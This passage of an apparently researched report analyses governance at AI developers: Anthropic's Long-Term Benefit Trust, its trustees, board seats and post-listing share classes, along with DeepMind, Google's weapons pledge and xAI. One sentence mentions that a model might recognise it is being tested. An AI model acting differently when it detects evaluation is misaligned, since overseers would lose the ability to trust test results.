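The first trustees were Jason Matheny, chief executive of the policy research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl, who runs the development charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah, who heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who now serves on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee; and Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US.

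| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic's board appoints the first five | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 |
| 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

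The trust has not had all five trustees since Matheny left. He resigned to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Nobody replaced either of them for over a year. During that time, the three remaining trustees, each of whom also ran or helped run another organisation, held the right to elect most of Anthropic's board.

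Fontaine is chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Anthropic presented his appointment as a response to AI's growing effect on national security. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was not an obvious replacement for either of the safety specialists. When Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment, it also reported that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms, which left the trust with one fewer member than before. Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined on 9 July, according to *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026). Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating and later served as the university's dean of science.

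One seat was still empty because Cuéllar had left in August, after about seven months as a trustee, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

Cuéllar's move exposes a gap in the independence rules. Anthropic says that trustees own none of its shares, take no part of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. Those rules cover trustees' finances while they are in office, but not what they might earn afterwards. Anthropic can offer a senior executive far more than it pays a trustee, so a trustee who might want such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with management. No published evidence suggests that this affected Cuéllar's decisions. Governments often make officials wait before joining a company they have supervised. Anthropic could require the same of its trustees, but it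 does not appear to have announced any such rule.

### The directors the trust elected

The trust was slow to use its power over the board. Its first known choice was Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, who joined in May 2024. Anthropic had said it would add a fifth director, but when it announced Kreps's appointment it also said that Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was leaving, so the board still had four members.

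| Date | Event | Seats the trust could fill | Seats it had filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Kreps joins | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| July 2024 | Second stage of the phase-in | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | Final stage of the phase-in | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief and White House official, joins | Not announced | 3 |
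| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joins | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 4 of 7 | 3 |

Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026 and said that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. The trust had by then held the right to appoint a majority for about 17 months. Its majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned on 22 May, and his seat was still empty in early October.

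The count of four is partly an inference, because Anthropic did not say who had elected Liddell. Stockholders had elected the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, the preferred investors' director, so loops inferred that the trust had elected Liddell. Some commenters on Stein-Perlman's post thought instead that Daniela Amodei's seat had passed to the trust in November 2024 and that the trustees had left her in it. Both accounts could be right, because Anthropic later enlarged the board from five seats to seven. If the commenters are right, Anthropic's president spent over a year in a seat meant for independent oversight.

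Kreps's empty seat left Anthropic's board with three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by stockholders, which made a tie possible. According to loops, the September 2026 certificate lets the chief executive break a tie unless he has a conflict of interest in the vote. If the two groups had disagreed over releasing a model, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have decided the matter.

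The trustees kept the legal right to restore their majority at any time by choosing a new director. To use it in a dispute, though, they would have needed to see the dispute coming and find a suitable person before the board voted. The long gaps may reflect careful recruitment, since few people are qualified, willing and free of conflicts. The trustees may also have seen no urgent need for a majority because they expected the board to agree.

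Among the directors the trust elected, Hastings is the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026. To hide a safety problem from the directors the trust chose, Anthropic's managers would have to hide it from that committee.

### From AI safety to public service

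Stein-Perlman considered Matheny and Christiano the trust's two AI safety experts, and worried in 2024 that the trustees might not replace them with other experts in the field. They have not done so, and the four trustees in October 2026 were a global health executive, a national security specialist, an economist and an astrophysicist. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that month, nevertheless lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the company intends the trustees to have. None of the directors the trust is known to have chosen has a background in AI safety research either.

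Trustees mainly choose directors and decide whether to keep them, which takes judgement about people more than knowledge of neural networks. Bernanke has run an institution through a crisis in which every option was unpopular, and his career does not depend on Anthropic's approval. If he resigned in protest, newspapers around the world would report it, which is not true of most AI safety researchers. Narasimhan's industry has long experience of proving to regulators that a product is safe before selling it, and Anthropic's safety committee has to judge a similar question.

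The disadvantage is that the trustees depend more on Anthropic to tell them what is dangerous. Their right to request information helps only if they know what to request. A specialist such as Christiano might notice that a safety test was too easy, or that a model had probably recognised that it was being tested, while an economist would be more likely to accept the company's summary. OpenAI's outside directors had a similar problem in 2023, when they relied on executives to tell them about safety reviews.

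Trustees whose expertise is in other fields may still be concerned about AI. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post pointed out that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone. The trustees could also hire technical advisers, since their agreement with Anthropic entitles them to resources as well as information. But having at least one trustee who can question the company's researchers directly would still be better than relying on committed generalists with good advisers, and the trust has an empty seat for such a person.

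*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who called relying on five people for such important decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He said the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The later appointments probably reduced that doubt, because the newer trustees had established reputations elsewhere, but Cuéllar's move to management raised it again.

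### Whether the trustees have opposed management

There appears to be no public record of the trust opposing a decision by Anthropic's managers, removing a director or refusing to reappoint one against the company's wishes. The trustees may have agreed with every important decision, never raised their objections, or argued in private and either won or lost.

Three years without a public dispute is weak evidence about whether the trust has real power, because open conflict would be rare either way. Directors who know that the trustees can replace them may give way before a disagreement becomes public. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a trust with real power had a 10% chance of clashing publicly with management in three years, and a powerless trust had a 2% chance. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would, after seeing no clash, lower their estimate of the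 chance of real power from 50% to 48%.

The trustees' published statements are not much more informative, because Anthropic usually publishes them. When Bahl and Robinson left, both praised the company's leaders in the announcement that welcomed Cuéllar. The Public Benefit Report, which Anthropic plans to issue every year, also closes with a commentary from the trust (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees could use it to disagree publicly, and a commentary that criticised a particular decision would be much better evidence of independence than a friendly one.

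Records of private disagreement would be even better. The delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested became public only when Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit, and Anthropic's trustees do not appear to have faced similar questions under oath.

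## The trust's powers after Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes before the company prepared to sell shares to the public. In August 2026, the company was planning a special class of stock to help protect the founders from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The next month, it asked shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

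The trust kept the right to elect four of the seven directors. Zinner dates this right to February 2026. Before the listing, common stockholders elected two of the other three directors and preferred investors elected one. The founders can now decide all three of those seats.

### The five classes of shares

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
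| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |

The general vote covers matters that stockholders decide together, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warned against adding the founders' and the trust's powers together as if they were percentages of one vote. The founders hold most of the stockholder votes, and the trust chooses most of the directors.

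Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without reducing the founders' 50.1%. A majority of the founders who remain in Founder LLC decides how to vote the share, so four of the original seven are enough. If no majority agrees, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together, these shares make up about a tenth of the company. The founders have pledged to donate them but may still keep the attached votes. Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

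Anthropic's largest suppliers own a large share of its stock but have almost no voting power. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both in Class N shares. Google, Microsoft, the chip designer NVIDIA and four other technology companies bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the public one. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. While the founders' share exists, such sales only change how the 49.9% is divided.

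On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker asked who could say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. The answer depends on which decision is being made.

### A shareholder proposal

Four founders can defeat a stockholder proposal even if every other stockholder supports it. They could block a pension fund's proposal that Anthropic publish the results of every safety test, or an activist investor's proposal that it release models faster. Anthropic warned in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

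Ordinary investors would decide the matter only if the founders deadlocked. In that case, a 70–30 split among Class A shares would produce a 70–30 result overall. Seven founders voting yes or no can tie only if someone abstains, but six can tie even if everyone votes.

The trust cannot vote on such proposals, but it has some influence over what happens if one passes. Shareholder proposals in the United States are usually advisory, so the board could decline to act on one, and the trust elects most of the board.

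### The removal of a director the trust elected

Suppose instead that the four directors elected by the trust vote to delay a profitable model, and the founders want to remove one of them. The founders' 50.1% does not extend to these directors' Class T seats. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" them, so the founders would have to persuade the trustees.

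Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If the trust could not obtain it, the trust could fill only three seats on its own, the same number as the founders. If Amodei kept his tie-breaking vote as chief executive after the listing, a dispute over one seat could then give him the deciding vote.

Even with all four seats filled, the trustees cannot tell the directors how to vote. Directors have their own duties to the company and may disagree with the people who chose them. According to Anthropic's filing, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz wrote before the filing that the trust could stop company decisions, but the trust's clearest way to do so is through directors who agree with it.

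### A sale of the company

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Anthropic wants to avoid the position Twitter's directors were in when Elon Musk offered to buy the company. They might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum. But in Gadinis's view, refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders, because Musk offered so much more than their advisers thought Twitter was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh the public's interest against the price.

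Anthropic's share structure makes it easier to keep refusing a sale of the company. Under Delaware law, a merger ordinarily needs approval from the board and then from shareholders with most of the voting power. The directors elected by the trust can block it in the board vote, and the founders can block it in the shareholder vote.

A bidder that bypassed the board and bought every Class A and Class N share directly from investors would own the entire claim on Anthropic's profits but have only 49.9% of the general vote. The founders could still choose three directors and the trust four, so the bidder could not elect any.

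The founders and the trustees also have different reasons to refuse a bid. At the listing price of $83, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. A bid 50% higher would add $10 billion, of which a founder who kept the pledge to donate 80% would retain $2 billion. The trustees own no shares, so they would gain nothing. A founder who was tempted by the money or tired of running the company would therefore still have to persuade directors chosen by the trustees to approve the sale.

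### A change to the trust itself

The founders cannot abolish the trust by calling an ordinary stockholder vote. In Delaware, a company's board must propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it, and the trust elects most of Anthropic's board. A class of stock also gets its own vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. The trust holds the only Class T share, so it could block such an amendment by itself.

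An override therefore has to work through some other procedure, which loops had already inferred must lie in the trust's own agreement.

Mowshowitz, who read the October filing closely, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". Anthropic's description of the share classes is consistent with this. Founder LLC's votes count on general matters, and Class E gives employees a separate vote on a few specific matters, which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". But Anthropic does not connect the employees' vote with the trust on the filing's cover page, so the claim that the two groups together can overrule the trustees rests on Mowshowitz's reading of the full filing.

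If he is right, an override needs the support of a majority of the founders and the required share of the employees' votes, but not the trustees' consent. Outside investors could not bring one about.

This would be a large change from the earlier terms that Longterm Wiki described, which gave investors a role in one of the two override routes and possibly in the other. Replacing investors with employees protects the trustees from people who bought Anthropic's shares only to make money, but protects them less from the company's managers, whom the trust is supposed to oversee.

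Employees might be a good check on the founders. Many join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they know more about its models than outside stockholders do. But they work for the founders, who can promote or dismiss them, and their shares lose value if a safety dispute hurts the company. On Mowshowitz's reading, they could use their votes to help the founders defeat the trustees, whereas OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023 and had to threaten to leave to get Altman back.

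How often they would do so depends partly on the majority required. If half of the Class E votes were enough to override the trust, a popular chief executive would probably get them easily. If an override needed 85%, slightly more than 15% of the votes could block it, and a committed group of safety researchers might supply them.

Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the Class T share would pass to another holder. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, even if the new holder had no obligation to the mission. But the new holder could elect directors who interpreted those provisions very differently. Anthropic explained that it wanted "to preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

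### When most of the founders have left

The founders' share expires once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, their combined voting power does not shrink as founders leave, so if only three remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

After the share expires, Class A holders would have the whole general vote. Amazon's and Google's shares would matter more, because anyone who bought them would normally get votes with them. The public could then elect its own directors, but the trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

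The board would also divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year to a three-year term. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to discourage hostile takeovers. At an ordinary company with seven directors, a bidder would normally have to win elections in two successive years to take control of the board. Delaware law also generally prevents shareholders from removing directors with staggered terms without cause.

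Staggered terms would add little to Anthropic's defences while the trust elected four directors, because a bidder could never win more than three seats. They would matter much more if the trust lost its powers, because a buyer who controlled most of the Class A votes might then have to wait a year or more to replace a majority of the directors. That would give the existing board time to find another buyer or go to court.

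### The controlled-company exemption

Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" when one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors. Such a company may opt out of some of the exchange's rules on independent directors, on the theory that a controlling owner can protect its own interests. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. Without it, the company would have needed independent directors to oversee nominations. The trust exists to make the board more independent of management, but its control of the board lets a senior manager sit on a committee that would usually exclude her.

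Daniela Amodei's place on that committee probably changes little about the board itself, since the trust chooses four directors and the founders can choose the rest. It may matter more for the trust, because the trustees, who appoint new trustees by majority vote, must notify the committee first. Amodei will therefore hear about a proposed trustee in advance and can raise objections. Zinner describes a duty to give notice, not a veto, so the trustees can ignore Amodei's objections, though those who value a good relationship with the company may prefer not to.

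### Whether founder control protects the mission

In a draft filing, Anthropic justifies the founders' share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026, a copy of a Reuters article). Investors who buy shares to make money may lose patience when Anthropic delays a product or spends heavily on safety research. Under founder control, they can sell their shares but cannot replace the people responsible.

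Companies often give founders extra votes through a separate class of stock. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class. Technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because stronger companies are better able to insist on extra votes for their founders. The figures measure returns to investors, so they do not show whether founders with extra votes keep promises to the public.

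The main objection to the share is that it protects the founders' judgement even if that judgement does not serve the mission. Four of the seven founders can decide a general vote, and two of the seven are siblings who hold the company's top two jobs. If the founders became overconfident about a model's safety, or wanted to use Anthropic's technology to gain political power, stockholders could not stop them. Inside the company, only the trust and its directors could oppose them, and the founders might be able to overrule the trust with employees' support.

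Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is the right sort of counterweight, because he thinks it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' careers and role support his view. None of the four in office at the listing was an AI safety specialist, and according to the filing they have no role in strategy. A good governance body can still help by refusing to tolerate dishonesty, insisting that directors see test results and replacing a chief executive who misleads them.

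### Pressure from the share price and from suppliers

At the Nasdaq ceremony, Dario Amodei said that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Mowshowitz found the filing more guarded and thought it played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan was to use AI to improve AI, and the company warned that it would lose to rivals if this failed. Directors who slowed that work for safety would be holding back the plan on which investors had bought their shares.

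Investors cannot vote out the directors the trustees choose, but they can sell their shares. A 10% fall from the listing price would reduce the value of each founder's holding by about $2 billion on paper. It would also reduce the value of employees' shares and make recruiting more expensive. The trustees would lose nothing, which is a good reason to have them choose most of the directors.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argued that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. Anthropic could afford a short pause. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the listing, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion more from the share sales. The total is about three and a half times the $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year after 30 September.

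A long pause would be harder because the company has commitments of roughly $900 billion over many years. Suppliers' contracts also give them influence that their shares do not. Rijo reported that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and other contracts specify what happens if Anthropic does not pay its rent for computing equipment. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic, but a director considering a delay would still have to take them into account.

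### What critics had asked to see

Stein-Perlman asked in 2024 who owned Anthropic's voting shares and how large a majority could overrule the trust. loops asked in October 2026 for the full trust agreement, and for the voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust could elect. The listing answered a good part of this:

| Question | What became public |
|---|---|
| Who holds the votes? | The founders' company has 50.1% of the general vote and Class A holders share the rest; Amazon's and Google's Class N shares have no general vote |
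| Who chooses the trustees? | The existing trustees, by majority vote, after notifying a board committee; terms last a year and are renewable without limit |
| Can the trust elect whomever it likes? | One of its four seats has an additional approval requirement, according to Zinner |
| Who can overrule the trust? | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

These answers reduce the suspicion that Amazon or Google secretly controlled the trust. They also confirm Stein-Perlman's broader worry that the trustees' independence depends on other people's consent, though those people now appear to be insiders rather than investors.

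Small differences in the wording of the agreements could change the outcome of a dispute. An override that takes effect immediately would let the founders and employees reinstate a chief executive on the day the board dismissed him, while a waiting period would give the trustees time to make their case. It also matters whether overruling the trust means reversing a single decision or ending its power to elect directors.

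## Structures dropped at Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic still have at least part of the structures their founders designed. DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, spent years asking for a structure of its own and did not get it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started as a public benefit corporation and gave up that status about fourteen months later. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and deleted the promise in 2025.

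### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, and Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. *DeepMind and Google*, an article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, reports that early investors such as Peter Thiel earned a 5,000% return, or about 51 times their money. OpenAI's original cap of 100 times the investment would not have limited them. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of the sale, under which DeepMind would operate as a separate entity.

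In the year before the sale, Google and DeepMind signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. 9to5Google, summarising the *1843* article, reported that the contract stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. The agreement also gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

If that description is accurate, Google agreed to more than OpenAI's investors, who accepted a limit on their profits in 2019. Google accepted that it might own a company without controlling that company's most important product. But the description comes from a person familiar with the deal, and neither company appears to have published the contract or the names of the board's members. The public therefore could not tell who would decide that a system was AGI, or what the board could do if Google ignored it.

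The contract was also weak from the day of the sale, because Google then owned DeepMind and so controlled both parties. It was as if Schelling's house buyer had made his bet with a company he owned. Unless the contract gave rights to the founders personally or to an outsider, nobody independent of Google could have sued to enforce it.

### The bid for a separate legal form

After the sale, DeepMind's managers negotiated with Google for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spinout and adopting a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021).

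In a partial spinout, Google would have kept some of DeepMind's shares and given up the rest. How much control it lost would have depended on who received the shares it gave up and which shares carried voting rights.

The nonprofit structure would have gone further. British nonprofits often use a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. The members promise to contribute a small sum, often £1, if the company fails, and its rules usually bar it from paying them profits. If DeepMind had taken this form, Google would have had to give up its shares, and with them the right to DeepMind's profits, the money from any sale and the power to choose all its directors. An independent board could then have decided what to do with AGI. Google could still have bought access to DeepMind's research by contract, but DeepMind would have been free to refuse.

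Google had good commercial reasons to refuse. It had paid $600 million for DeepMind and supplied its cash and computing power, and under the proposal it would have kept paying for research that other people controlled. DeepMind's managers could point out that Google had already accepted the principle in 2014, when it agreed that an ethics board should control AGI. The new structure would have made that promise much harder for Google to break.

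DeepMind could not adopt the structure by itself, because British company law gives a sole shareholder almost complete power over a company. The shareholder can dismiss the directors by a simple vote and rewrite the company's constitution. Founders can entrench a clause, making it harder to change than the rest, but shareholders can still change it by unanimous agreement, so a sole shareholder can change it alone. Before the sale, DeepMind's founders could have avoided this by giving an outside trustee a special share with its own veto, much as Anthropic later did with its Class T share.

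The directors' legal duties gave DeepMind no more leverage. DeepMind's statement for 2024, *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, reports that the directors intended to promote the company's long-term success. The Act defines success as the benefit of the company's members, and DeepMind's only member is its owner. The Act allows a company to adopt a different purpose, which its directors must then pursue, but DeepMind's owner would have to approve it.

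DeepMind's managers could put real pressure on Google only because they and their researchers could leave. This gave them less leverage than they had in 2013, before the sale, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose DeepMind is worth $10 billion to Google as an ordinary subsidiary but only $4 billion as an independent body that licenses its work. If the founders insist on independence before the sale, Google can either pay $600 million for something worth $4 billion or get nothing, so it should accept. After the sale, Google already has the $10 billion subsidiary, and granting independence would cost it $6 billion. It should refuse unless it would lose more than that from the resignations. The more valuable the technology becomes, the more independence costs the owner, so founders in this position should expect to get their best terms before they sell.

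Google's parent, Alphabet, called off the talks in late April 2021. Singh reported that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The board's members would know the technology and might catch mistakes, but most of them worked for the company they would have to overrule, the opposite of what DeepMind had asked for.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis ran the combined laboratory and still had a good deal of personal influence over how Google developed AI, but that influence had no legal basis and depended on his keeping the job. In August 2026 he stepped aside as chief executive for a role that lets him concentrate on science, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that the mission to build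 AI responsibly had not changed and that his main focus was delivering Google's plans for its Gemini models. Kavukcuoglu may care about safety as much as Hassabis does, but Hassabis could not pass on his personal standing. An independent board would have kept its powers when the chief executive changed.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google made its promise about weapons under pressure from its staff. In September 2017 it had signed a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it, and dozens resigned the following month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). On 7 June Pichai published a set of AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue.

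The list ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, as quoted in City AM's *Google chief executive Sundar Pichai sets out AI principles*. It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Google could still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and healthcare.

The same day, Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) that Google "honors its contracts" and would complete the existing Maven contract but not seek another. Because the Pentagon held a contract, Google kept working for it despite objections from its staff. Google's promise about weapons was not backed by a contract, and Google could edit the website where it was published at any time.

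On 4 February 2025, Google removed the whole passage titled "AI applications we will not pursue" from its AI principles, after six years and eight months. In *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Love, Solon and Alba (2025) confirmed the removal from screenshots of the earlier page. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had since published their own standards. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to build AI that "supports national security".

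These reasons for working with democratic governments do not explain why Google needed to drop its ban on weapons, because the old principles already allowed such work. The post never mentions the ban. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that a spokesperson asked about the change only referred to the post.

Google replaced the list with a promise to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh" the risks. This is more flexible than a fixed list, which can become outdated. But outsiders could compare a weapons contract with the old list and see whether Google had broken its word. Only Google can make the new assessment, because only it knows what it counted as a benefit and how much weight it gave each risk.

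About fifteen months later, in April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The contract states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) considered this wording unenforceable. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own.

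The old pledge might not have prevented this deal. Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure people, and Greene had acknowledged in 2018 that Google could not control everything customers did with its technology. Google's lawyers could have argued that the pledge never covered general-purpose models. But the company would have had to make that argument in public, to employees who remembered why it had made the pledge.

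Employees had been the pledge's only enforcers, and by 2026 they had less power. Nearly 600 signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about a thousand, but Google went ahead. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Google could also argue that refusing would put it at a disadvantage, because OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products.

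Alex Turner, a research scientist, left after spending two months trying to prevent the deal. In his essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he reports that Hassabis insisted Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That could be true of the period since the 2025 rewrite, but the principles have changed since 2018. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, also resigned over military contracts. Individual resignations like these threaten Google far less than the mass departure OpenAI's directors faced in 2023, when nearly the whole staff was ready to move to one employer.

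### xAI's benefit status

xAI was formed on 9 March 2023, according to Nevada's online business register (SilverFlume, 2023). Musk made it a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, with the stated purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment", The Decoder reported. Nevada law required it to publish an annual report assessing that impact against a third-party standard.

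The status restrained Musk very little. A material positive impact is a much vaguer aim than making AGI safe, and a company could plausibly meet it by selling a useful chatbot. According to Fan and Nguyen, Musk was xAI's only director. No other director could outvote him, and there were no trustees who could replace him. The annual report was probably the most useful part for the public, since outsiders could have compared it with the company's conduct.

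xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024, according to Nevada filings described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was by then suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose, in an earlier case than the one that went to trial in 2026. The inconsistency is embarrassing for him, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI broke its promises, and xAI had never taken charitable donations.

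State benefit corporation laws usually require two-thirds of the votes in each class of shares before a company can give up benefit corporation status. xAI does not appear to have published the result of any vote. If the usual rule applied, investors with their own class of shares could have blocked the change, but they had little financial reason to. xAI completed a $6 billion funding round at a $24 billion valuation in the same month as the change. New investors may have preferred an ordinary company, though no published evidence connects the funding round to the change.

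The only notice the public got was xAI's filing in Nevada's public records, and the press did not report the change until August 2025, some fifteen months later. In the meantime, Fortune (2025) still described xAI as a benefit corporation in a May 2025 article about OpenAI's restructuring, as did Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, in a long study of AI companies' governance. OpenAI, by contrast, must now give California 21 days' notice before its nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission.

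During those months, in March 2025, xAI bought X, Musk's social media company, in a share exchange that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. Musk was on both sides of the deal. Fan and Nguyen raised concerns that xAI might use X's data to train its models without users' consent. A benefit corporation would have had to consider the effect on those users, which might have affected the decision, although Musk alone would have made that judgment.

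SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. Benefit corporation laws usually require the same two-thirds vote before a benefit corporation can merge into an ordinary company, so xAI had probably removed a step from the deal by giving up the status early. Any new promise by xAI's managers would now need SpaceX's support, just as DeepMind's proposals needed Google's.

Fan and Nguyen chose OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for their study because all three had adopted unusual structures out of concern about AI safety. By the time the study appeared in spring 2025, only OpenAI and Anthropic still had such a structure.

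## Who can enforce or amend these promises

The table lists who has a right to enforce each promise that AI developers made or that researchers proposed to them, and whose consent is needed to change it. The entries describe each promise as it stood in December 2026 or, if it has ended, while it lasted.

| Promise | Who could enforce it | Who could change or end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to stop and assist | Nobody outside OpenAI | OpenAI |
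| OpenAI's profit cap (ended 2025) | The nonprofit; attorneys general for the public | The nonprofit's board, with investors' consent if a change hurt them |
| Limit on Microsoft's licence to AGI (ended by April 2026) | OpenAI | OpenAI and Microsoft together |
| Windfall Clause (never signed) | The distributors | The signatory and the distributors together |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | No outside party named | Probably Anthropic's board |
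| Anthropic founders' 80% pledge | No outside party named | Each founder |
| OpenAI Foundation's control of the business | The Foundation; California and Delaware under the 2025 terms | The Foundation, after 21 days' notice to California |
| OpenAI's mission-only rule on safety | Stockholders with a large enough holding; California and Delaware | The company's board and stockholders, if the states agree |
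| Anthropic's duties as a PBC | Stockholders with a large enough holding | The board and a majority of stockholder votes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic and qualifying groups of its stockholders | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
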